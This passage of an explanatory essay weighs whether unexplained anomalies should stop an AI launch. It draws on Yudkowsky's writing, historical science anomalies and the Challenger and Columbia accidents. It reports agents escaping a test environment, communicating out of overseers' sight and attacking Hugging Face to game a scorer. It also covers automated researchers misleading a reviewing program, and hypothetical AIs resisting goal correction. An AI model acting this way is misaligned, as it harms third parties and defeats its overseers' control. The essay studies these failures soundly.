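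Another commenter extended the objection to technology in general. The water-wheel has a non-zero chance of leading to humanity's downfall, the commenter argued, so by the same reasoning its inventors should have waited for proof that it was safe. Since nobody can provide such proof, they would have kept theorising until someone less careful built a water-wheel.

One reader replied to Phil that Pascal had no good reason to consider Christianity more likely than a religion that saves only non-Christians, and that the argument for Friendly AI did not have this weakness. Another pointed out that if the risk from AI were low enough, people could neglect it in favour of dangers such as asteroids, which they know how to reduce by spending money. This brings back probability, which Phil thought the argument had left out. Yudkowsky answered in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that the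 size of the payoff is not the flaw in Pascal's argument, and that a large payoff does not make its probability small.

This reply works if the probability is around 3%, but that figure is hard to reconcile with the premise about ignorance. If nobody can rate a problem they do not understand, nobody can say that its chance of being essential is as high as 3%. A defender needs some positive reason to think that the problem could matter, for instance that it affects what the AI will maximise. Water-wheels also fail two of the other premises, because they do not search for flaws in their own design and their owners can stop and rebuild them. An argument from ignorance alone would apply to too many technologies, but very few involve a powerful optimiser that nobody can switch off.

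A problem nobody understands might be more important than it looks, or less. These possibilities do not cancel out when rating a single problem, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Suppose someone's best guess is that a problem has a 0.1% chance of being essential, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the guess is badly wrong and the true figure is 10%. The average is then 1.09%, about 11 times the best guess. *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, describes the religious equivalent of the objection that unknowns cancel out, in which a god who punishes believers offsets one who punishes unbelievers. The objection is stronger against the decision to wait, since waiting may also have dangers that nobody understands.

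### How much understanding is enough?

A reader of the 2008 post asked how Yudkowsky would ever be sure there was no landmine, since any experts who checked his work might be yes-men, the hardware might fail, and an AI that shuffled its own code to find useful new functions might produce a disastrous one by accident. If "fully understood" meant ruling out every such possibility, no project could ever launch.

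Vladimir Nesov, a frequent participant, defended a lower standard in a comment that Yudkowsky approvingly answered with "Who's channeling me?" Nesov wrote that a plan people know to have a 1% chance of success counts as a design for Friendly AI, and that they should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely. They need to know where the 1% comes from, because a hopeful guess would not count. He compared partial progress to finding 100 bits of a 150-bit key, where ten more bits found at the last minute would be useless without the other 40. A computer could try all of the roughly one trillion remaining combinations, but only if it is allowed more than one attempt.

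In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky proposed a test that may mistake a nonperson for a person but must never clear a model that is a person. In theory, such a test requires solving only half of the mystery of consciousness, although he doubted that anyone could stop halfway.

Security practice suggests that designers can sometimes avoid the problem altogether. Instead of encrypting a password file and hiding the key, programmers can store a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that lets the computer check a password without being able to recover it. They then no longer need to assume that nobody can read the file. The expert in MIRI's dialogue treats bounced emails the same way. She does not know where they might go and does not want to have to study it, so she looks for a way to avoid sending anything sensitive. Allowing designers to avoid a problem is a better rule than requiring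 them to understand it fully, because a team can then remove a blocker by changing the design. But the team has to understand the new design well enough to know that the problem is gone.

### Investigate, do not launch, or do not build?

If some parts of the design are essential and nobody can yet tell which, it is worth some effort to investigate unexplained problems in the doubtful parts, even if the assumptions of permanence and hard takeoff turn out to be wrong.

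The case for a ban on launching depends mainly on the premises about optimisation and permanence, and it covers only some problems. The problem must plausibly affect the AI's goals, its restraints, or something the AI could do on a vast scale, as with the conscious models. There must also be no reliable limit on the harm and no design that avoids the problem. When these conditions hold, the fact that people who do not understand the problem consider it minor is not a good enough reason to launch. The case is somewhat stronger if confusion about one problem suggests confusion about others, particularly after a surprise, but it does not depend on that inference.

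A ban on building also assumes that a program could pass the point of no return while its makers still regard it as an experiment. In 2008 a commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he really thought he was one step away from setting off a landmine, and did not believe he was that close. By 2017 Yudkowsky was considering whether a system might make a breakthrough while running overnight. He suggested measuring the system's improvement and suspending the system after a set amount of it, until a programmer had checked the progress. Building could then continue, if someone knows how to measure improvement and the suspension works.

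## How often have small unexplained problems mattered in science and engineering?

The case for taking unexplained problems seriously depends on how often they turn out to be essential, and the 3% figure used to illustrate it was invented. History seems the obvious source of a real figure, because astronomers, physicists and engineers have found small discrepancies for centuries, and the causes of some are now well known.

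### Two planets off course

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and astronomers soon had trouble predicting its position. When Alexis Bouvard published tables of its motion in 1821, he left out the oldest sightings because no single orbit fitted both old and new. The new tables also became inaccurate. By the mid-1840s the error was about two arcminutes, roughly a fifteenth of the full Moon's apparent width. Some astronomers wondered whether Newton's law of gravity held at such distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge assumed instead that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

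Le Verrier later found a smaller discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round, and from Earth it appears to advance by about 5,600 arcseconds a century. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these and the pull of the other planets for about 530. Le Verrier reported an unexplained remainder of 38 arcseconds in 1859, and Simon Newcomb later raised it to 43. At that rate, the discrepancy would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for decades, and a few reported seeing it, but it does not exist. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without any adjustment.

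So an excellent astronomer used the same remedy for two similar discrepancies, and it worked once. Mercury is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to stop work over an anomaly. Its anomaly revealed a limit of Newton's theory, but astronomers who ignored it for those 56 years could still predict eclipses and discover comets. If they had stopped, they would have lost that work without obviously bringing relativity any closer.

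### Two false alarms

NASA launched the Pioneer 10 and 11 spacecraft in 1972 and 1973. Radio tracking later suggested that both had an extra acceleration towards the Sun of about 8.7 × 10^-10 metres per second squared, about ten billion times weaker than gravity at the Earth's surface. Over a year, this shifts a spacecraft by about 400 kilometres, while the craft travels nearly 400 million. After John Anderson and colleagues reported the effect in 1998, physicists proposed explanations including dark matter and new laws of gravity.

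After recovering old tracking and temperature records, Slava Turyshev and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the cause was heat. Heat radiation carries momentum, and the spacecraft emitted more of it on the side facing away from the Sun. The power needed is the craft's mass times the acceleration times the speed of light, or about 65 watts for a 250-kilogram craft. The onboard generators produced more than 2,000 watts of heat.

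The second false alarm was resolved much sooner. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos sent 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in Italy had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team estimated its uncertainty at about 10 nanoseconds. Within months it found a loose fibre-optic connection that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, and a clock fault that partly offset the resulting error. Another experiment in the same laboratory found no sign that neutrinos travel faster than light.

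Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that a scientist who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom get significant work done. One of his examples is the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth. Newton's calculation gave only half the perigee's observed motion, and the mismatch went unexplained for sixty years. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most carried on using it. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the law was correct and mathematicians had been applying it wrongly. Kuhn doubted that there was a general answer about which anomalies deserve concerted study, though he thought it mattered whether an anomaly challenged a fundamental principle or got in the way of a practical application.

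His advice suits a field where a wrong guess mostly wastes time, but ignoring an anomaly in a vehicle with people on board may kill them.

### The O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings in each joint between segments were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings. The Commission reconstructed how both came to accept that it did.

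| Date | What they found | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened slightly instead of closing | Thiokol scheduled no further tests of the gap, while a NASA engineer called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" |
| November 1980 | The second ring might not seal once pressure passed 40% of the maximum | NASA still classed the joint as having a backup |
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a ring in flight for the first time, by 0.053 inches | Nobody raised it at the next flight's readiness review |
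| December 1982 to March 1983 | Managers accepted that the second ring was not a reliable backup | NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded rings in two joints | NASA recorded that no remedy was required |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, soot got past rings in several joints | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
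| June to July 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and had lost 0.171 inches | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 decision relied on a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and on a test in which a ring still sealed after losing 0.095 inches, a margin of about 5%. The nozzle ring inspected in 1985 had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, told Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the other joints too. Mulloy answered that a weak leak test had failed to catch a ring that could never have sealed, and that NASA had since strengthened the test. Ride's reasoning is the same as the argument that a surprise in one part of a design casts doubt on the rest.

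NASA therefore had a launch blocker, but Mulloy could lift it himself before each flight, and his superiors apparently did not know it existed. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer recommended closing the problem while his colleagues were still trying to fix it. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called that listing an error.

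### The foam

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003 with seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris like this, yet on the shuttle's first flight in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300.

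The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. NASA called a problem "in-family" if engineers had seen it before and believed they understood it. It reserved "accepted risk" for a threat that was "known and understood", with a cause unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither condition for accepted risk, because engineers were still studying the cause and cameras had recorded it on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images.

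One part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, shed some of the largest pieces. The Board found seven cases in 72 missions with good enough images, or about 10%. The sixth came in October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, when foam tore a hole in the insulation on a booster. NASA had listed every earlier bipod loss it knew of as an anomaly, which meant that someone had to resolve it or show that it was harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, with a deadline after the next flight, and they later moved the deadline to after Columbia's. A safety office estimated a 99% chance of no further loss from that area, but it counted only the flights since the last case it knew about. The Board also thought that pressure to finish part of the International Space Station on schedule had influenced managers.

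NASA had received a much clearer warning in 1988, when debris from a booster knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis. The tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander believed that re-entry heat might otherwise have burned through.

### How damage came to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the decision to launch Challenger and published a book on it in 1996. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people redefine an abnormal result as normal in small steps. According to Columbia Magazine's summary of her account, the engineers' repeated fixes to the O-rings seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

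Safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger's last flight. Even if each launch had carried a 12% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been about 5%. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette".

In *System Effects*, Vaughan points out that the shuttle was still an experimental vehicle and that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. Eroded rings and lost foam therefore didn't stand out, and each decision to fly made sense to the people who made it, so she did not think the managers were simply reckless. The Columbia Board's chapter *History As Cause* (2003) presents both accidents the same way, but according to the NASA history *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote that chapter,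 so it is not independent support.

Her account also supports Kuhn's point. If NASA had stopped for every anomaly, the shuttle might never have flown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The models ran as agents, working through tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI reported in August that agents had escaped their test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of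 the agents joined the attack.

Part of the cause was an apparently minor defect in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI described them as searching for solutions.

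The incident only partly resembles the O-ring story. AI researchers say a model is "reward hacking" when it earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI called this a common problem, but said it worked constantly to reduce it and had patched the vast majority of the cases it had seen, which is different from rating it an acceptable risk.

OpenAI's staff were more tolerant of some individual warning signs. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another, and around the end of that month an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, on-call staff traced a security alert to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day,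 agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's models got better at cheating through training, a process with no equivalent in the O-ring case. They sometimes received a reward after going out of bounds, which made them more likely to do so again, and OpenAI found that this behaviour had increased during a training run for the model that led the attack. Of all these cases, this is the best evidence that an optimiser can find a small error and enlarge it. It is not evidence that such damage is permanent, because OpenAI shut the models down and both companies could repair their systems. METR did not examine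 the earlier incidents in training, so the account of what happened in May comes only from OpenAI.

### Why the cases give no rate

Four of the six older cases mattered, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often small anomalies matter, because people remember these cases for how they ended. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 anomalies matter, and that historians write about 80% of those but only 0.5% of the rest. A reader will then come across eight that mattered and about five that did not, and may put the rate at around 60% when it is 1%. Hardly anyone writes about a loose cable that is fixed the same day, and even the Pioneer drift and the early neutrinos are famous only because physicists thought they might overturn a theory.

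The Columbia Board nearly made a similar mistake. Five of the seven known bipod foam losses had happened on Columbia, and the Board at first considered criticising NASA for missing the pattern. It then realised that NASA had usable images of the bipod from 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but only 14 of Discovery's 30. Columbia probably had more known losses because it had better camera coverage.

The bias can also work the other way. When engineers fix a dangerous fault early, there is no accident to remember, so some problems that would have been essential are missing from the record too.

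A fair estimate would need a list of anomalies drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. Vaughan's description gives a rough idea of what such a list might look like for the shuttle. If, purely for illustration, each of the 113 missions had produced 20 new anomalies, the two that proved fatal would be about one in 1,100. Investigators also looked into many suspicious details that turned out to be irrelevant to the loss of Columbia, including the wiring, a chemical spill, a "rough wing" and space weather, according to findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

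### Could anyone have told them apart?

In the scientific cases, the size of the anomaly was a poor guide to its importance. The neutrino result and the Pioneer drift were each about six times their estimated uncertainty, yet both had ordinary explanations. Background knowledge was more useful. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had reached the Earth only a few hours before its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison was not conclusive, because the supernova neutrinos had much lower energies than OPERA's. Still, for reasons like this, many physicists suspected a mistake even though they could not locate it.

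The shuttle engineers had more information. They knew that a leaking joint could destroy the shuttle, because from December 1982 NASA's own list of critical parts gave the effect as loss of the vehicle and crew. They did not know how likely a leak was, but they had data that could have helped. According to the Commission, O-rings suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. On the eve of the launch, when the forecast was far colder than on any previous flight, managers looked only at the flights with damage and saw no pattern.

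The pattern is less obvious without hindsight. The count of three in the Commission's table covers only the type of joint that later failed. With the nozzle joints included, 10 of the 20 warmer flights had some damage or signs of heat, and chance alone would produce the cold-weather pattern about 9% of the time. Still, Thiokol's engineers had good reason to treat the joints separately, because by August 1985 they had named the type that later failed as the greater risk. They had also tested how well the rubber sprang back after being squeezed. It stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained contact after ten minutes at 50°F.

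*Power to Explore*, Marshall Space Flight Center's official history, recounts that the Commission considered the accident predictable. The engineers could more plausibly have predicted it than the people who approved the launch, who according to the Commission did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

Specialists did not fully foresee the Hugging Face break-in either. One of the outside investigators published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But the staff on call on 27 June could see that agents meant to be isolated were communicating, without having to predict an attack on another company or explain why the agents were leaving messages.

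## Can such problems be left for the AI to solve?

Deferral means leaving a problem for the AI, or for later people, to solve after launch. Yudkowsky's designs of 2001 and 2004 both depended on it. If people cannot reliably tell which small problems matter, they might leave that job to an AI that can. An AI more capable than its makers should be better at philosophy as well as engineering, and a Friendly one would want to correct their mistakes. In December 2008, however, Yudkowsky described a problem that he thought designers could not defer.

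### Models that might be people

The problem was that an AI's models of people might be conscious. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky explained why an AI might build such models without anyone asking it to. Just as astronomers found Neptune by calculating the motion of a simplified Uranus, an AI trying to predict the people around it would simulate simplified minds. Its best model of a person would have to predict what that person says about being conscious. If asked whether it was conscious, an accurate model of Yudkowsky would answer that it seemed to be, for much the same reason that he would. He thought such a model was likely to be a person, but he wasn't certain.

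Yudkowsky expected AI designers to brush the problem aside, and he answered some of their excuses in advance. One was that an AI clever enough to create conscious models will be clever enough not to. He asked how anyone could know this, since a fairly young AI might produce a conscious model of its own programmers before it understood what it was doing. Another was that the models would contain abstractions, which would keep them from being conscious. He replied that a part marked "abstract" still interacts with the other parts, and the whole might still be conscious.

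If Yudkowsky was right that an AI's models of people could themselves be people, an AI might kill trillions of them while it was learning and then go on to be perfectly Friendly. He acknowledged that someone might still excuse finishing quickly by saying that the future outweighed those deaths, but he thought anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

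### A test that may err in one direction

Yudkowsky called his safeguard a "nonperson predicate". It is a test that returns 1 for every person and either 1 or 0 for anything else. The AI may run a model only if the test returns 0, which proves that the model is not a person. If the test returns 1, the model may or may not be a person.

| | The test returns 0, so the AI may run the model | The test returns 1, so the AI must not run it |
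|---|---|---|
| **The model would be a person** | Forbidden error: the AI may create a person and then delete them | Correct |
| **The model would not be a person** | Correct | Permitted error: the AI loses a harmless model |

If an AI considers a trillion models, 1% of which would be people, and the test wrongly clears one in a million of those, the AI would still create 10,000 people. Wrongly blocking half of the harmless models would make the AI's predictions of human behaviour less accurate, but it would not kill anyone.

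Designers could use several such tests together. Because none of them ever returns 0 for a person, a 0 from any one is enough to clear a model. Yudkowsky hoped that a quick test would clear the vast majority of models and leave only models of people for slower, more specific tests. He admitted that he had only trivial tests, such as one that always returns 1. That test is safe, but an AI using it could not model anything.

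A commenter wondered whether the task was impossible for the same reason as the halting problem. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If consciousness is similar, nobody can write a test that gets every case right, but a test that errs in only one direction could still exist. Any program without loops or other repetition is certain to stop, so a checker can clear all of those and refuse to clear the rest. Readers suggested comparable rules for consciousness, such as clearing anything that cannot learn, or any calculation that does not repeatedly feed its results back into itself. Each rule depends on a theory of consciousness that might be wrong. One reader had considered 10 or 20 candidates and found only one useful, and even that one would probably limit the AI's understanding of other minds too severely.

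### Which problems belong to the designers?

The first comment under the post appears to be Robin Hanson's, judging by a later reader's aside. He could not tell which problems Yudkowsky expected the AI to answer and which the designers had to answer before building it. He argued that there would be little reason to build the AI if the designers had to settle every hard moral question first, and he asked why they had to settle this one.

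The reply was that the AI would have to "understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious". The concern is that the AI could simulate conscious beings before it understood consciousness, which doesn't depend on people being better philosophers than a superhuman AI. Another reader missed this at first, arguing that an AI with humanity's values would not want to torment its models, and that people were unlikely to find the problem much easier than a massively powerful machine would. Both claims may be true of the finished AI. The same reader then asked whether the worry was that the AI might need to simulate the torture of zillions to solve the problem, which was roughly correct.

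Someone else asked whether a human working on the problem would run the same risk. A commenter thought not, because what we imagine is not detailed enough to count as a person, but was uneasy about novelists who are cruel to their characters. If that is right, human designers have an odd advantage over a superhuman AI because they can think about people without creating any. An early AI with equally crude models would share this advantage and could safely help.

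Psy-Kosh, a frequent commenter, suggested another way for the AI to contribute. If a hypothesis fails the test, the AI could still study its abstract mathematical properties without simulating it, as long as that reasoning also passed the test. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction between simulation and abstract reasoning was important. These points weaken the case for solving consciousness before launch, but the AI still needs a working safeguard before it can model people in detail.

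The discussion also distinguished between two easily confused questions. An AI that acts on humanity's wishes needs to know whose wishes to consult and which beings are conscious. Its designers could settle the first question by pointing to the people who exist now, without worrying much about borderline cases. They could then leave the second to the AI, if they were sure it would find the answer without creating conscious beings in the process.

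### Keep the models, or never start them?

Some readers thought that storage could replace the test. Tim Tyler argued that death is bad mainly because valuable things get lost, and that a digital person's data can be kept. Another commenter would let the AI run any model, provided it reserved enough capacity to preserve a copy. A third noted that a fully deterministic AI would not need the copies, because a complete log of its inputs would be enough to recreate any past state.

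The 2001 design had already included such a log for a different purpose. Yudkowsky called it a "flight recorder" and wanted programmers to use it to search an AI's past for the moment when it decided to hide its intentions. He expected that only very large and well-funded projects could afford one.

Storing the models is a sensible way to defer the problem, because nobody has to decide straight away which of them are people, and whoever understands the question later can still revive them. But storage only protects against loss and can't undo mistreatment. A commenter who worried more about mistreatment imagined an AI simulating Yudkowsky on fire to find out whether people like being burned.

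Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to the AI itself in a post soon afterwards. He advised people with too much power to do only what they must and to avoid anything they cannot undo. A non-conscious program can always be made conscious later, but nobody can undo the creation of a person. He imagined trillions of conscious AIs that are peaceful, support themselves, demand the vote and want above all to make giant cheesecakes. Humans would have to either deny these people rights or let them turn nearly all of the galaxy into cheesecake. He thought nobody should create a new intelligent species until they, or some better decision process, understood the consequences. He was willing to leave that decision to a superintelligence as long as it was not conscious, because building a conscious one would already create such a species.

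One reader suspected that the idea of sentience would not hold up under closer examination, in which case looking for nonperson predicates might be like looking for "nonfairy predicates". Designers who had held back would then have avoided a danger that did not exist. But they could still change course once they found out, which is the main reason to prefer the reversible choice when waiting does little harm.

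### How the 2001 design would correct its makers

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He did not expect perfection, but he wanted an AI that could find and correct mistakes in its own goals. But an AI normally has a reason to protect its goals. Suppose an AI has three goals, is certain of all of them, and a programmer tries to remove one. The AI predicts that its future self will pursue all three if it stops him and only two if it doesn't, so it stops him.

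Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its goals as hypotheses about what is truly Friendly. Suppose the AI assigns a goal an 80% probability of being correct, and the programmer is nine times as likely to object to a wrong goal as to a correct one. If the programmer objects, the probability falls to about 31%, which gives the AI a reason of its own to drop the goal. If the AI had started at 100%, no objection could have lowered the probability.

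He warned that merely attaching a probability to each goal would not work. The number might only measure how strongly the AI pursues the goal, and the AI might then start pursuing whatever signal raises or lowers the number. He illustrated this and other failures with four versions of a conversation that begins with a programmer telling an AI to love its parents. The AI takes this as an instruction to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

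In the first version, the AI refuses to change its goals because the change would result in fewer copies. In the second, it has a higher goal of satisfying the programmer, so it proposes to rewire his brain until he is satisfied. In the third, it treats what he says as evidence of what a sane version of him would want and accepts the correction, but it has already transformed the Midwest. In the fourth, it considers that a ten-second delay would do very little harm compared with obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it asks first.

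The design still needed something correct to start from. Yudkowsky compared this with a self-improving program, which needs enough working code to work out how to improve itself. He hoped that AIs built by different teams would then converge on the same values, however much the teams disagreed, because even moral philosophers rely partly on factual beliefs and on standards such as consistency. But if AIs with slightly different starting values end up with very different ones, the AI can no longer be expected to correct a small error at the start.

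### What the 2004 proposal left open

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* went further and left the content of morality almost entirely to the AI, which was to derive it from people's wishes. Designers would not have to decide what a good society looks like, but they would still have to specify whose wishes count, how to extrapolate them, and how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. The proposal would leave even the method of extrapolation to people's wishes, with the result "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". But the AI needs an initial method to find out how people would wish it to extrapolate, which the designers have to supply.

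*The problem of pseudofriendliness*, a later LessWrong post, points out another gap in the 2004 plan. The plan uses a superintelligence to work out what a Friendly AI should want, so for a while that superintelligence will not yet be Friendly. Readers suggested rules of thumb it could follow during this period, such as assuming that killing people is unlikely to be Friendly, or that random changes to the world are likely to be bad because people have already put great effort into arranging it as they like. Neither rule clearly forbids running detailed models of people, and the superintelligence seems to need very good models to work out what someone would want if they knew more.

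In the same thread, a supporter of deferral compared the designers' task to writing a compiler, which translates programs from one language to another. A correct compiler can translate a giant program that the compiler's author has never seen and does not understand. Similarly, designers might pass humanity's values to an AI intact without knowing what those values imply. An opponent objected that programmers first have to test and debug a compiler on simpler programs, and that an AGI is far harder to build. The supporter answered that testing could not settle the matter, because a capable AI that expected people to judge it by its behaviour might act as though they had corrected its goals. If so, designers cannot leave the method of transfer for later.

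### When is deferral safe?

Taken together, these cases suggest that designers can safely leave a problem to the AI if three conditions hold:

1. The harm comes only after the AI is competent to deal with the problem.
2. The AI wants to deal with it.
3. The error leaves the AI able to deal with it.

The conscious models and the loss of the Midwest both violate the timing condition. An AI that refuses correction does not want to deal with the problem. An AI that rewires its programmer has damaged its only source of information about what he really wanted, so it can no longer find the mistake.

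The earlier formula for expected harm, p × h × (1 − r), treated repair as a single event. If the problem is left for the AI, the harm has two parts. The first, h₁, happens before the AI can deal with the problem, so it remains however well the AI turns out. The second, h₂, comes later. If w is the chance that the AI wants to repair the problem and a is the chance that it then can, the expected harm is p × [h₁ + h₂ × (1 − w × a)]. With w and a both at 90%, 19% of the later harm remains. To reduce that to 1%, both would have to be about 99.5%.

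Most of the early subproblems turn out to have a part that can wait and a part that cannot.

| Subproblem | What the AI could work out later | What it needs from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping its goals while rewriting itself | Better methods of checking changes | Protection during the first rewrites, because a drifting AI may lose the wish to repair the drift |
| What to value | The answers to most moral questions | Uncertainty about its own goals and a wish to improve them |
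| Which decision theory to follow | A better theory | A rule good enough to recognise a better one |
| Tiny probabilities of vast gains or losses | A general solution | A limit that stops it from giving in to the first absurd threat |
| Modelling people without creating them | A theory of consciousness | A nonperson predicate or a cruder limit on its models |

So Hanson was right that designers need not answer every hard question themselves, but this one cannot be left entirely to the AI, as Yudkowsky argued. Designers can defer the full solution if a cruder safeguard works until then, but they must understand that safeguard well enough to trust it. That may be nearly as hard as solving the problem itself, particularly if confusion about one part of a design tends to spread to others.

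### Handing the research to AI

AI companies now use a form of deferral that starts earlier. They ask existing models to help with alignment, the modern name for making AI systems behave as people intend, rather than launching a superhuman AI and hoping that it will correct its own goals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether such models could "help align themselves". In its experiment, published in April, Claude looked for ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones.

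A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five copies of the AI worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single processor and posted the score on a shared forum, then started again.

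The score came from three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the new method closed. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another counts as 40%. Making no progress on even one benchmark reduces the total to zero, which discourages the agents from improving one score and neglecting the rest. Another Claude program read each method's code before training and rejected any method that used the test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

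The share of the gap that the agents closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Models trained with these methods also did better than the untrained models in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents awkward situations for another over several turns of conversation.

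Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was uneven, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In its summary, Anthropic compares an average of 85% for the agents on deception with 20% for the humans, but the 20% is an average of six people's single attempts.

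The experiment closest to the old idea of deferral had a weaker model work on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, and the early version had already had some alignment training. The score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the score the researchers reported also both came from Petri, which probably inflates the result.

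This arrangement does much better on timing than the plans of 2001 and 2004, because people can throw away a badly trained model before they release it and the agents doing the research are not superhuman. It is less clear that the agents pursue the goals their makers intended. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They cautioned that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a future one might.

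### Failures without a benchmark

The agents could improve only what somebody had already measured. Another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), includes this limit in its title and drops the word "Reliably". People chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and admitted a benchmark only if the untrained model already showed the fault and had room to improve. Among the things that could go wrong, Chen and colleagues mention failures that were "too minor in weaker models to justify evaluation" but might become dangerous in stronger ones. An automated researcher has no score to improve for these failures. One remedy they suggest is to train a model to predict the next generation's new failures from the history of earlier generations.

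The check for unwanted side effects shows how a small loss can go undetected. Anthropic's summary says that the methods worked without degrading the models' other capabilities. But an appendix to the study reports that scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check missed these falls because it had so few test questions that it could only detect falls of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no real effect, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times, assuming the results were independent. The other version of the study says more cautiously that the methods "largely" preserved capability.

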